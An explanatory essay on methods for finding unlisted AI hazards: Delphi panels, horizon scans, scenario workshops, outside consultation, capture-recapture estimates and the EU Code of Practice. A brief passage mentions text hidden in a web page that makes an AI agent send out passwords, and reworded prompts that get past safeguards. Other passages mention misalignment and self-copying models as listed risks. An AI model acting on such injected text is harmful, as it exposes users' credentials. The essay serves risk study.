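# Expert panels, horizon scans and outside consultation as ways to find new AI hazards

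## What are these methods, and why ask outsiders about AI hazards?

Expert panels, horizon scans, scenario workshops and outside consultation are ways of asking people what could go wrong with a technology. They matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models test them against a list of dangers, which includes only those that somebody thought of. The hope is that other people will name dangers missing from the list.

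### Hazards, risks and lists

A hazard is something that can cause harm. With AI it may be a behaviour of the model (it confidently gives false medical advice), a capability (it can write working malware) or a pattern of use (people in crisis turn to it instead of a doctor). A risk is a hazard together with how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. This distinction comes from safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI practice departs from older safety standards, gives high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples of hazards. The standards also use a wider term, "risk source", which covers things that are harmless in themselves but can still give rise to risk, such as poor data or confusion over who makes a decision. For AI, hazards and these other risk sources are hard to tell apart, and it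 is simpler to call both hazards.

A company's internal team is the staff who decide which hazards to test for. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document describing which severe risks the company tracks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped guide.

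Most of these documents set conditional rules. The version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI's ability to improve itself. If a model reaches "High" in any of these, meaning that it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, the company must apply safeguards and security controls. If it reaches "Critical", meaning that it could open up new routes, the company must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

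If a company applied only those rules, an image generator that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes would pass every test and trigger no safeguard, because it can't help with virology, find software flaws or do AI research. Yet Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI to make non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, and name it, along with unlawful surveillance, as a prominent risk that existing frameworks emphasise less. Neither risk appears in their table of what twelve frameworks cover. The nearest entries are child sexual exploitation, in Cohere's framework, and unlawful discrimination at scale, in Nvidia's.

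A hazard is "unlisted" if it is absent from the list a developer or rule-maker is working from at a given date. Developers may already know about such a hazard. They know that fake nudes exist, for example, but a company may forbid them in its usage policy and still leave them out of its framework. The date matters because the lists change. In 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) and models that copy themselves without help. Someone who warned such a developer about manipulation in 2024 was naming an unlisted hazard, but by 2026 it was on the list.

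Some gaps follow from the way developers build the lists. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover less systematically what it has access to and where people use it. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to a payments system, and a list of capabilities has no obvious place for that risk.

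### Finding, estimating and ranking

Risk assessment includes at least three activities, though people often speak of it as one. Finding a hazard means describing something that could cause harm. Estimating means judging how probable and how severe the harm would be. Ranking means ordering hazards so that the worst get attention first. Safety standards make similar distinctions. In the scheme that Ziosi and colleagues follow, risk identification is the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". Risk analysis then determines likelihood and severity, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand, to decide which risks are acceptable and which to deal with first.

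A little notation makes it plain why the difference matters. Suppose a list holds *n* hazards, and hazard *i* has probability *pᵢ* of causing harm of severity *sᵢ* in a given year. The expected harm from everything on the list is

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Better estimates correct the values of *p* and *s*, and ranking sorts the terms by size, but neither adds a term. A hazard that nobody listed contributes nothing, as if it were impossible. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation criterion that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An engineer can check an aircraft against that figure only for failures that somebody has already described.

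These jobs are easy to confuse because a single exercise can do more than one of them, and because a ranking looks so much like knowledge. If organisers ask a hundred specialists to score a list of twenty risks, they will get averages, spreads and a ranking, but they may not learn of any new hazards. Conversely, if an outsider names a new hazard but can't give any idea of how likely or serious it is, the internal team has little reason to put it ahead of the dangers it is already working on.

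### The four methods

A *Delphi panel* is an anonymous survey in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show the experts the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own. The purpose is to reach a considered group judgement that does not simply follow the most senior person. This makes the method suitable for estimating and ranking. A panel can also find hazards, but only if the questionnaire lets the experts add them.

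A *horizon scan* is an organised search for early signs of little-known developments. Participants collect candidates from research, news and their own contacts, then score them and keep a short list. The main aim is to find candidates, and the scoring serves to narrow them down.

In a *scenario workshop*, participants work through an imagined course of events to see what could go wrong. This is also a way to find hazards, especially harms that need several things to happen in sequence. Engineers have older methods that are similar. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system, then asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. For a chatbot, applying "more" to the length of a conversation would lead the team to ask what happens on the five-hundredth message. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such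 techniques are hard to apply to general-purpose AI because they were designed for bounded, predictable systems.

*Outside consultation* is the loosest of the four methods. A developer may interview specialists in a field such as biosecurity, meet civil society groups, or survey people whom its products affect. It may also use external red teaming, in which outsiders test the model for harmful or unexpected behaviour. The main aim is again to find new hazards, although red teams also measure how easily someone can cause a harm that is already on the list.

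Expert elicitation is the general term for collecting specialists' judgements by a fixed procedure meant to limit bias. A Delphi panel is one form of it. Any session that generates ideas can be blank-slate, starting with no list of risks, or seeded, starting with one. Starting with a list helps people remember obvious risks, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning from earlier work that ready-made catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

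How standard are these methods as ways of finding AI hazards? Bengio and colleagues list seven practices for risk identification:

- bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws
- expert consultation, which in their description includes users and affected communities
- fishbone diagrams, which trace an incident back to its possible causes
- forecasting
- risk taxonomies
- scenario planning
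- threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about

The table of risk identification practices includes two of the four methods, scenario planning and consultation. The Delphi method and red teaming appear in a separate table of practices for analysing and evaluating risks. Horizon scanning is in neither, but Bengio and colleagues say the tables only give examples, so its omission doesn't mean they reject it. But the two identification methods they single out as prominent are threat modelling and risk taxonomies, and an internal team can do both without consulting outsiders.

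### What outsiders can and cannot see

The simplest reason to ask outsiders about AI hazards is that they know things developers don't. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard from the engineering body IEEE that, for self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people whose interests a developer should consider. A wheelchair user, for example, can tell an engineer which pavements force people into the road, which the engineer usually wouldn't know otherwise.

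Outsiders also have different incentives. A developer's staff who find a new hazard may have found a reason to delay a release, and Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment. Academics and campaigners have no release to delay, but a campaigner may see every new product as an instance of the campaign's subject, and a researcher gains more from a striking hazard than from a dull one. These incentives are a reason to expect outsiders to find more hazards and also to raise more false alarms.

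Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products and large numbers of people use them. The people affected may also notice, from experience, a problem that no test before release could have produced.

All this is plausible, but much of it remains opinion. Bengio and colleagues write that risk analysis is "often considered" more likely to identify risks when it includes independent review, expertise from several sectors and the views of affected communities, which describes what people in the field believe. Measuring whether these practices help would require, among other things, a way to tell whether an identified risk was new to the developer.

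However, outsiders have limited access to models, and most cannot use one until the public can. Those a developer invites in earlier may only be able to type requests and read the answers, and Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such testing detects fewer risks than testing with deeper access. To interpret a model's behaviour reliably, an assessor may need information about its training data or internal workings, which developers are reluctant to share because of security and trade secrecy. Limited time and money also constrain outsiders. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when access or resources are limited, and that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

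Outside assessors may also be less independent than the word "outside" suggests. In early audits called "external", according to research that Ziosi and colleagues review, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. The scope matters most for finding unlisted hazards. A specialist contracted to test whether a model helps with biological weapons will look for that, so the testing will have the same gaps as the internal team's list.

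These considerations suggest that outsiders are most likely to find harms that come from how and where people use a model, and least likely to find harms that come from the inner workings of a system they have never seen.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has written rules on how developers should look for risks beyond the obvious ones. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's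 first requests for information*, 2026).

Companies that sign the Code must always address four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.1 also commits them to compile their own list of other "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". They start from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider information that is not tied to one model, information about their own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and anything relevant that the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts or other endorsed bodies have communicated. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

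The appendices are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the same text. The examples that signatories are to draw on when they compile the list include public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. However, one essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can produce fake nudes, so a signatory might well list this hazard at the first step and drop it at the next.

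None of this obliges a developer to consult outsiders. Measure 3.1 commits signatories to gather general information "using methods such as" eight listed options, joined by "and/or". Expert interviews and panels are seventh on the list, and lay interviews, surveys and community consultations are eighth. A signatory that relied on web searches, literature reviews and incident databases could comply, provided the search was broad and deep enough for the risk. In a recital, a preamble that explains the commitments, signatories "recognise the importance" of engaging representatives of civil society and academia, but they promise nothing specific there. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists "consultation with internal and external experts" among the processes through which companies identify risks. A reader could easily take this for a duty, but the official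 wording only allows such consultation.

A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe how it identified risks, so officials can at least see whether it consulted outsiders. The Code is firmer about involving outsiders at a later stage. Independent external evaluators must test the model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They test for systemic risks that the company has already identified, but the testing must include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviours, so evaluators may find a hazard that nobody asked them to look for.

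## How could one tell that a method found a hazard others had missed?

Suppose a developer consults some nurses, who point out that patients are using its chatbot to adjust their insulin doses. To credit the nurses with finding a hazard the internal team had missed, one would need to know that the hazard is real and that it wasn't already on the team's list. One would also need some reason to think the team wouldn't have found it soon anyway. This can only be inferred, because nobody can observe what the team would have done without the nurses.

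### Three senses of "new"

A method may find a hazard that nobody had thought of, or one that is known elsewhere but missing from the developer's list. It may also find a new route to a harm already on the list.

Hazards new to everyone are the hardest to confirm, because there is no literature to check them against. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. Its "unknown unknowns", which assessors neither know of nor understand, include failures from unforeseen combinations of factors. "Unknown knowns" are risks that people understand in theory but overlook in practice, for instance because the tests skip certain unusual cases.

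The people responsible for safety can miss a hazard that is already known elsewhere. In 2005 a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed, and the fuel formed a vapour cloud that exploded. According to Paltrinieri et al. (2012), in *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios*, none of the safety reports the law required for the site covered such an event. Neither the industry nor the authorities thought it possible, and the worst accident they considered credible was a large pool of burning fuel. Yet *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, a study of accidents that standard analyses fail to capture, notes that several similar events were already in the literature. If an expensive panel names a hazard like this, the fair comparison is with what a literature search would have found.

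New routes are easier to confirm. If a developer's list includes theft of customer data, and an outsider shows that text hidden in a web page can make an AI agent send out passwords, the developer can repeat the test. But new routes are also easy to overcount, because every reworded prompt that gets past a safeguard is in some sense a new route. A team could report hundreds of them without changing anyone's idea of what to test for.

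Whether a hazard counts as listed also depends on how broadly the list is worded. If the Buncefield reports had contained the entry "fuel escapes and ignites", the explosion would have been on the list, although precautions against a pool fire might have done little against a blast. Similarly, a developer whose list includes "misuse" could claim to have thought of nearly everything. It is more useful to count a hazard as listed only if its entry would have led the team to run a check, or build a safeguard, that dealt with the problem.

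### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence is a dated internal list that lacks the hazard, followed by an outsider's report of it and then an incident or repeatable test that confirms it. Because the list and the report both came before the confirmation, hindsight can't have shaped either. *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) uses "currency" for a related quality of a risk register, which is an organisation's record of its risks. A register has currency if it contains risks well before they materialise.

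This kind of evidence exists only if somebody keeps old versions of the risk register. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should document how the organisation identified its risks and how the entries changed between versions. But companies have reasons to keep the register confidential, since it may help attackers, and outsiders who cannot see it cannot show that a hazard was missing. A company could address this by depositing each version with a regulator. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Even then, the register may omit hazards that staff already know about, such as one an engineer raised in a meeting the week before. A single case, however well documented, shows only that a method worked once, not how often it works or how many false alarms it produces.

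Controlled experiments can measure how many hazards different methods find. Researchers randomly assign people to methods, give everyone the same system to examine, and count what each group finds. Experimenters have tested scenario workshops in roughly this way. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the method rather than the people. However, unless the developer's own staff form one of the groups, the experiment may show that one method works better than another without showing that either finds hazards the staff would have missed. Someone must also exclude duplicates and ideas that aren't real hazards, because otherwise a method that produces forty fanciful ideas will score higher than one that produces ten sound ones.

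Checking old predictions against what happened gives even weaker evidence. A hit is a hazard that somebody named before it appeared, a miss is one that appeared without anyone having named it, and a false alarm is one that somebody named but that did not appear. Several research groups' and panels' forecasts about AI are now old enough to score, but many predictions are so vague that they fit almost any harm. "AI will harm vulnerable people" fits a chatbot that encourages a suicide, a biased benefits system and a telephone scam. A prediction should count as a hit only if it was specific enough that it could have been shown to be wrong. Scorers also know what happened and will be tempted to read old predictions generously, which is a reason to set the scoring rules before they start.

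False alarms are also hard to score, because a warning looks mistaken if a developer heeds it and prevents the harm. A harm may also have occurred without being recorded. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the events in them may be those that drew the most public attention rather than the most probable or severe. Finally, a correct prediction doesn't show that the internal team had missed the hazard.

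The weakest evidence is a developer's own statement that outsiders helped. "We consulted forty experts, and their advice shaped our approach" could be true even if the experts named nothing new. Consultation makes a company look careful, so the company has a reason to publish such a statement whether or not the experts found anything. These statements are more useful when the company gives specifics, such as the hazard, the date and the change it made, because others can check them.

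### Why a list with gaps looks complete

An experiment that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978 suggests that an internal team's opinion of whether its list is complete would tell us little, though asking for it would be much simpler. They describe the experiment again in a later chapter (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

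Researchers gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches, plus a seventh category for "all other problems". The six were: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every hundred starting failures came from each category they could see. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". They later repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

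People who noticed that branches were missing should have added those branches' shares to "all other problems". The researchers calculated how large that category should have been by taking the shares given by people who saw the full tree and adding those for the missing branches to the one for "all other problems".

| Who | Number of people | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
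|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who never saw the battery branch were missing the cause that the full-tree group considered most common. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. For example, their average estimate for the ignition system was 34%, compared with 14% in the full-tree group.

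Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches removed, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. Still, the groups of mechanics were tiny, and even they failed to move more than half of the missing share. A follow-up study found a more worrying effect for anyone who keeps a list of hazards. People who saw a tree with branches missing also thought the car less likely to fail at all.

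Sixteen years later, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations. People may struggle to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the tree because it comes from a credible source. The results mainly supported the first, though uncertainty about categories added to the problem. If the same is true of AI hazards, urging an internal team to look harder for gaps may achieve little, while consulting people with different experience may help. However, the experiment measured how people divide up percentages, which is a different task from naming a missing branch when asked.

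### Estimating what nobody listed

People easily mistake things they haven't seen for things that don't exist because, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, "the observed catalog looks like the world itself." Biologists have the same problem when they count animals, and one solution is capture-recapture. They trap some animals, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. If little of it is, there are probably many more animals they haven't caught.

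Two lists of hazards can take the place of the two catches. Let *n₁* be the number of hazards on the internal list, *n₂* the number on an outside list, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. The outsiders found a fraction *m/n₁* of the hazards on the internal list. If they were no better or worse at finding those than any others, they also found about that fraction of all hazards, so *n₂/N = m/n₁*. Rearranging gives

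N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose the internal list has 40 hazards, the outside list has 30, and 20 are on both. The outsiders found half of the hazards on the internal list, so their 30 should be about half of all hazards, which makes the estimated total 60. The two lists together hold 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are missing from both.

Now suppose 28 hazards are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. The two lists together contain 42, so only about one hazard seems to be missing, and the team might reasonably conclude that its work is nearly done.

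But the overlap may be large because both groups worked from the same taxonomy. If a published taxonomy has 43 entries, and the internal team picks 40 of them while the outsiders separately pick 30, the two lists would share about 28 by chance alone. The formula would then give an estimate of about 43, which is the length of the taxonomy. The result would be the same whether there were 60 hazards or 600, because neither group could pick a hazard that the taxonomy lacks.

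People can converge like this without sharing a document. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, warns that testers with an open brief may gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that more attacks do not guarantee wider coverage. In aviation, an early plan for *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that merges accident records from several countries, included a capture-recapture estimate of the accidents missing from every list. Its compilers dropped the idea because the two global archives they meant to compare it with were already among its sources, so the overlap would have come from shared records. They note that a more elaborate statistical model would not have made the lists independent.

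Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the developer hires outsiders to look where its own staff have not, the lists may share only five items, and the formula gives 240. Matching the entries also takes judgement. *Four perspectives on safety analysis* compared four Nordic companies' reports on the same system and found that the companies used different terms for the same problem. In the example above, a scorer who recognised only 15 of the 20 shared hazards would get a total of 80 and conclude that 25 were missing from both lists. The formula also treats every entry as a real hazard. If ten of the hazards found only on the internal list are imaginary, the estimate should be 45 instead of 60.

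### What happened when software engineers tried it

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. In a software inspection, several people read the same code or design separately and note its defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that found inspections catch only 57% of defects on average, so an estimate of how many remain would help a team decide whether to inspect again. Researchers at Bell Labs were the first to try capture-recapture on inspections, but they didn't know the true number of defects, so they couldn't check their estimates.

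When researchers checked capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects in software, the estimates tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software work does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections, found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and underestimation was substantial.

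One false assumption is that every defect is equally easy to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors reading a document with 30 defects, under 48 combinations of conditions. In one combination, 20 defects are hard to find, 10 are easy, and both inspectors are good. With the probabilities they chose, each inspector finds 8.8 defects on average, and both find 5.3 of the same defects, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula gives a total of about 15. Together the inspectors have found about 12, so two or three seem to remain, when the true number is about 18. AI hazards surely differ in the same way. Two groups that both think of malware and bioweapons will seem close to a full list, however many subtler hazards both have missed.

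Even so, El-Emam and Laitenberger conclude that Chapman's variant of the formula is worth using with two inspectors. An inspection team only needs to decide whether to inspect the document again, and a wrong total can still lead to the right decision. If two inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the model estimates a total of 24, the error is 20%, but a team that requires at least 57% of defects to be found would rightly pass the document with either total. For hazard lists, it seems sensible to keep looking when the estimate is high, after checking that the entries were matched properly, but not to stop just because it is low.

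With more than two lists, the hazards that appear on only one can indicate whether others remain to be found. *The Statistical Compass* gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used only once. With so many words used only once, he must have known others that he never used. Similarly, if nearly half the hazards on ten separately compiled lists appear on only one of them, an eleventh list will probably add more.

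### How complete are formal hazard studies?

Safety engineers have also compared their methods with accident records, which is a harder test than comparing lists with each other, as capture-recapture does. In a 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas examined two methods, including the guideword-based hazard and operability study. Suokas had separate analysts study the same object in parallel, then compared their results with those of other methods and with accident records. The analyses produced much useful information but had "obvious deficiencies" in identifying what contributed to accidents. Suokas partly blamed the search procedures, which are closer to rules of thumb than to a fixed sequence of steps that would cover everything.

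Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, estimated how many of the factors contributing to incidents the methods would miss. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether the methods would have revealed it if engineers had applied them to the whole plant. The four methods were hazard and operability studies, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes by operators), failure mode and effect analysis (which asks how each component could fail) and the management oversight and risk tree (which covers failures of management).

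Overall, the researchers judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the contributors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and the flow of information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what an analyst would have seen. They also come from the kind of bounded system that engineers designed these methods for. If the pattern still holds for AI, it supports the expectation that outsiders have most to add on how people and organisations use a model.

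Accident investigations offer a less systematic check. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In these cases, formal analyses had left hazards undetected or unappreciated, and the paper attributes these failures to misapplication of the techniques. Such cases can show how analyses fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate because investigators only visit plants where something went wrong.

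No method finds every hazard, so some engineers have asked for a record of what nobody has investigated. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a Danish report on risk analysis at a chemical plant, Taylor argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. An AI developer could publish a list of the uninvestigated types without revealing specific weaknesses, so that outsiders would know where to start looking.

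## How does a Delphi panel work, and does it find hazards or only rank them?

In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, ran the first Delphi panel. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts' first, anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The rounds reduced the experts' disagreement, but nobody could check whether they made the estimates more accurate.

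The report stayed secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer's later account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), gave the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Consensus is a sensible aim when everyone is estimating the same quantity, but less sensible when the organisers want to hear about something that only one panellist has noticed.

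### The procedure, step by step

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features of a Delphi panel. Members answer anonymously, there are repeated rounds with feedback, and the group's final answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the group can reach a result without anyone having to give in. Dalkey designed these features to counter the faults of meetings, where the person who talks most has the most influence, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people feel pressure to conform.

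*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early Delphi study of the future. It had six panels, one each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

In the open-ended first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, then merged and pared the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each panellist gave the probability that each item would arrive in various periods. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each panellist thought an item had an even chance of existing. For reliable weather forecasts, the median of these years was 1975, and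 the middle half ran from 1972 to 1988.

The organisers judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 items. In the third round they announced this and invited objections. They used their own discretion to pick 17 of the other 39 items to explore further, reworded some of them, and asked panellists who had given unusual answers for their reasons. In the fourth round they printed the majority's view of each unsettled item beside the minority's reasons for disagreeing.

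One of these items was the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities. The median date was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, even though the minority had argued that the research had barely begun and that the public would object. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had helped narrow the answers. They stopped after four rounds. Other organisers stop when agreement passes a threshold they set in advance.

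In this design, a panel can find something new in the first round. Gordon and Helmer wrote that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs", although they added that some of the predictions had surprised them. The science panel's final list includes oral contraceptives and organ transplants, but also telepathy and comas long enough to serve as a form of time travel. An open question brings in both plausible and far-fetched ideas, so somebody then has to sort them.

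The automation panel estimated how serious a hazard was rather than finding one, because Gordon and Helmer had asked its members to think about unemployment caused by automation. Almost all agreed that the problem was very serious, and a third expected social upheaval. The panellists did, however, propose the ten countermeasures that the panel went on to rate, including a shorter working week and retraining for people who lost their jobs.

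### Delphi compared with ordinary meetings

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method on students, using questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by discussion and others by repeated questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and discussion to 7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

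A second experiment separated the effects of feedback and discussion. First, 23 people saw a summary of the group's initial answers and revised their own. The group's median became more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes, and the median improved on 9 and got worse on 8. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Compared with groups using whatever methods they liked, Delphi groups did better on 13 indices and worse on 2.

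These experiments were small, and *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), another RAND publication, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking. Later evidence was more favorable. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experimental literature and found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Compared with a simple statistical average of separate opinions, Delphi did better in twelve studies and worse in two, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

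There is fair evidence that Delphi improves estimates, at least compared with an unstructured meeting. We can infer little from this about how well it finds hazards, because lists of hazards have to be combined differently from estimates. Dalkey notes that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, and at least as much misinformation. When the members are estimating a number, the median deals with both, because guesses that are too high tend to offset guesses that are too low. A list of hazards has no median, so a panel can only merge its members' lists, which keeps every sound idea and every foolish one, or drop the items that few people named, which loses some of each.

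The IDEA protocol, which Hanea and colleagues described in 2017, closely resembles Delphi. Its letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts look into a question and each make a private first estimate. They then see the group's anonymised answers and discuss them. Each expert makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically. The main difference from a classic Delphi is that the experts talk to each other directly, which helps them discover when they have understood a question differently. Like the bomb panel, an IDEA group normally starts from a question that somebody else has written.

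### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In the largest exercise of this kind on AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

The researchers recruited panelists through their own database of specialists, participants' recommendations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions could qualify. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, risk managers at large companies, and government policymakers. Most panelists came from outside the frontier AI companies, which employed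 only nine of the 227 who named their type of employer.

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts risks from published frameworks into categories. The experts said which of the 24 they knew about and rated only those, so the number of raters ran from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If *p₁* to *p₅* are the shares that an expert gave to the five levels, the expected severity is

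S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

An expert who gave the five levels probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% would have an expected severity of 3.45. Each expert gave these probabilities once for a future in which organisations take no additional measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once for a future with practical, cost-effective measures. They also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible each type of actor was for dealing with it. In the second and third rounds, they saw the distribution of the group's answers and written reasons, and could change their own answers.

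These five risks came out as most severe under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
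| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The differences in severity are tiny and the intervals overlap, so the order within the top five means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical measures in place, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

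Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would count as a "catastrophe" here. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also warn against combining the 18 results to infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about that and the risks are probably correlated.

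The experts considered AI users and the affected public most vulnerable, and placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought the information, finance and national security sectors were most exposed.

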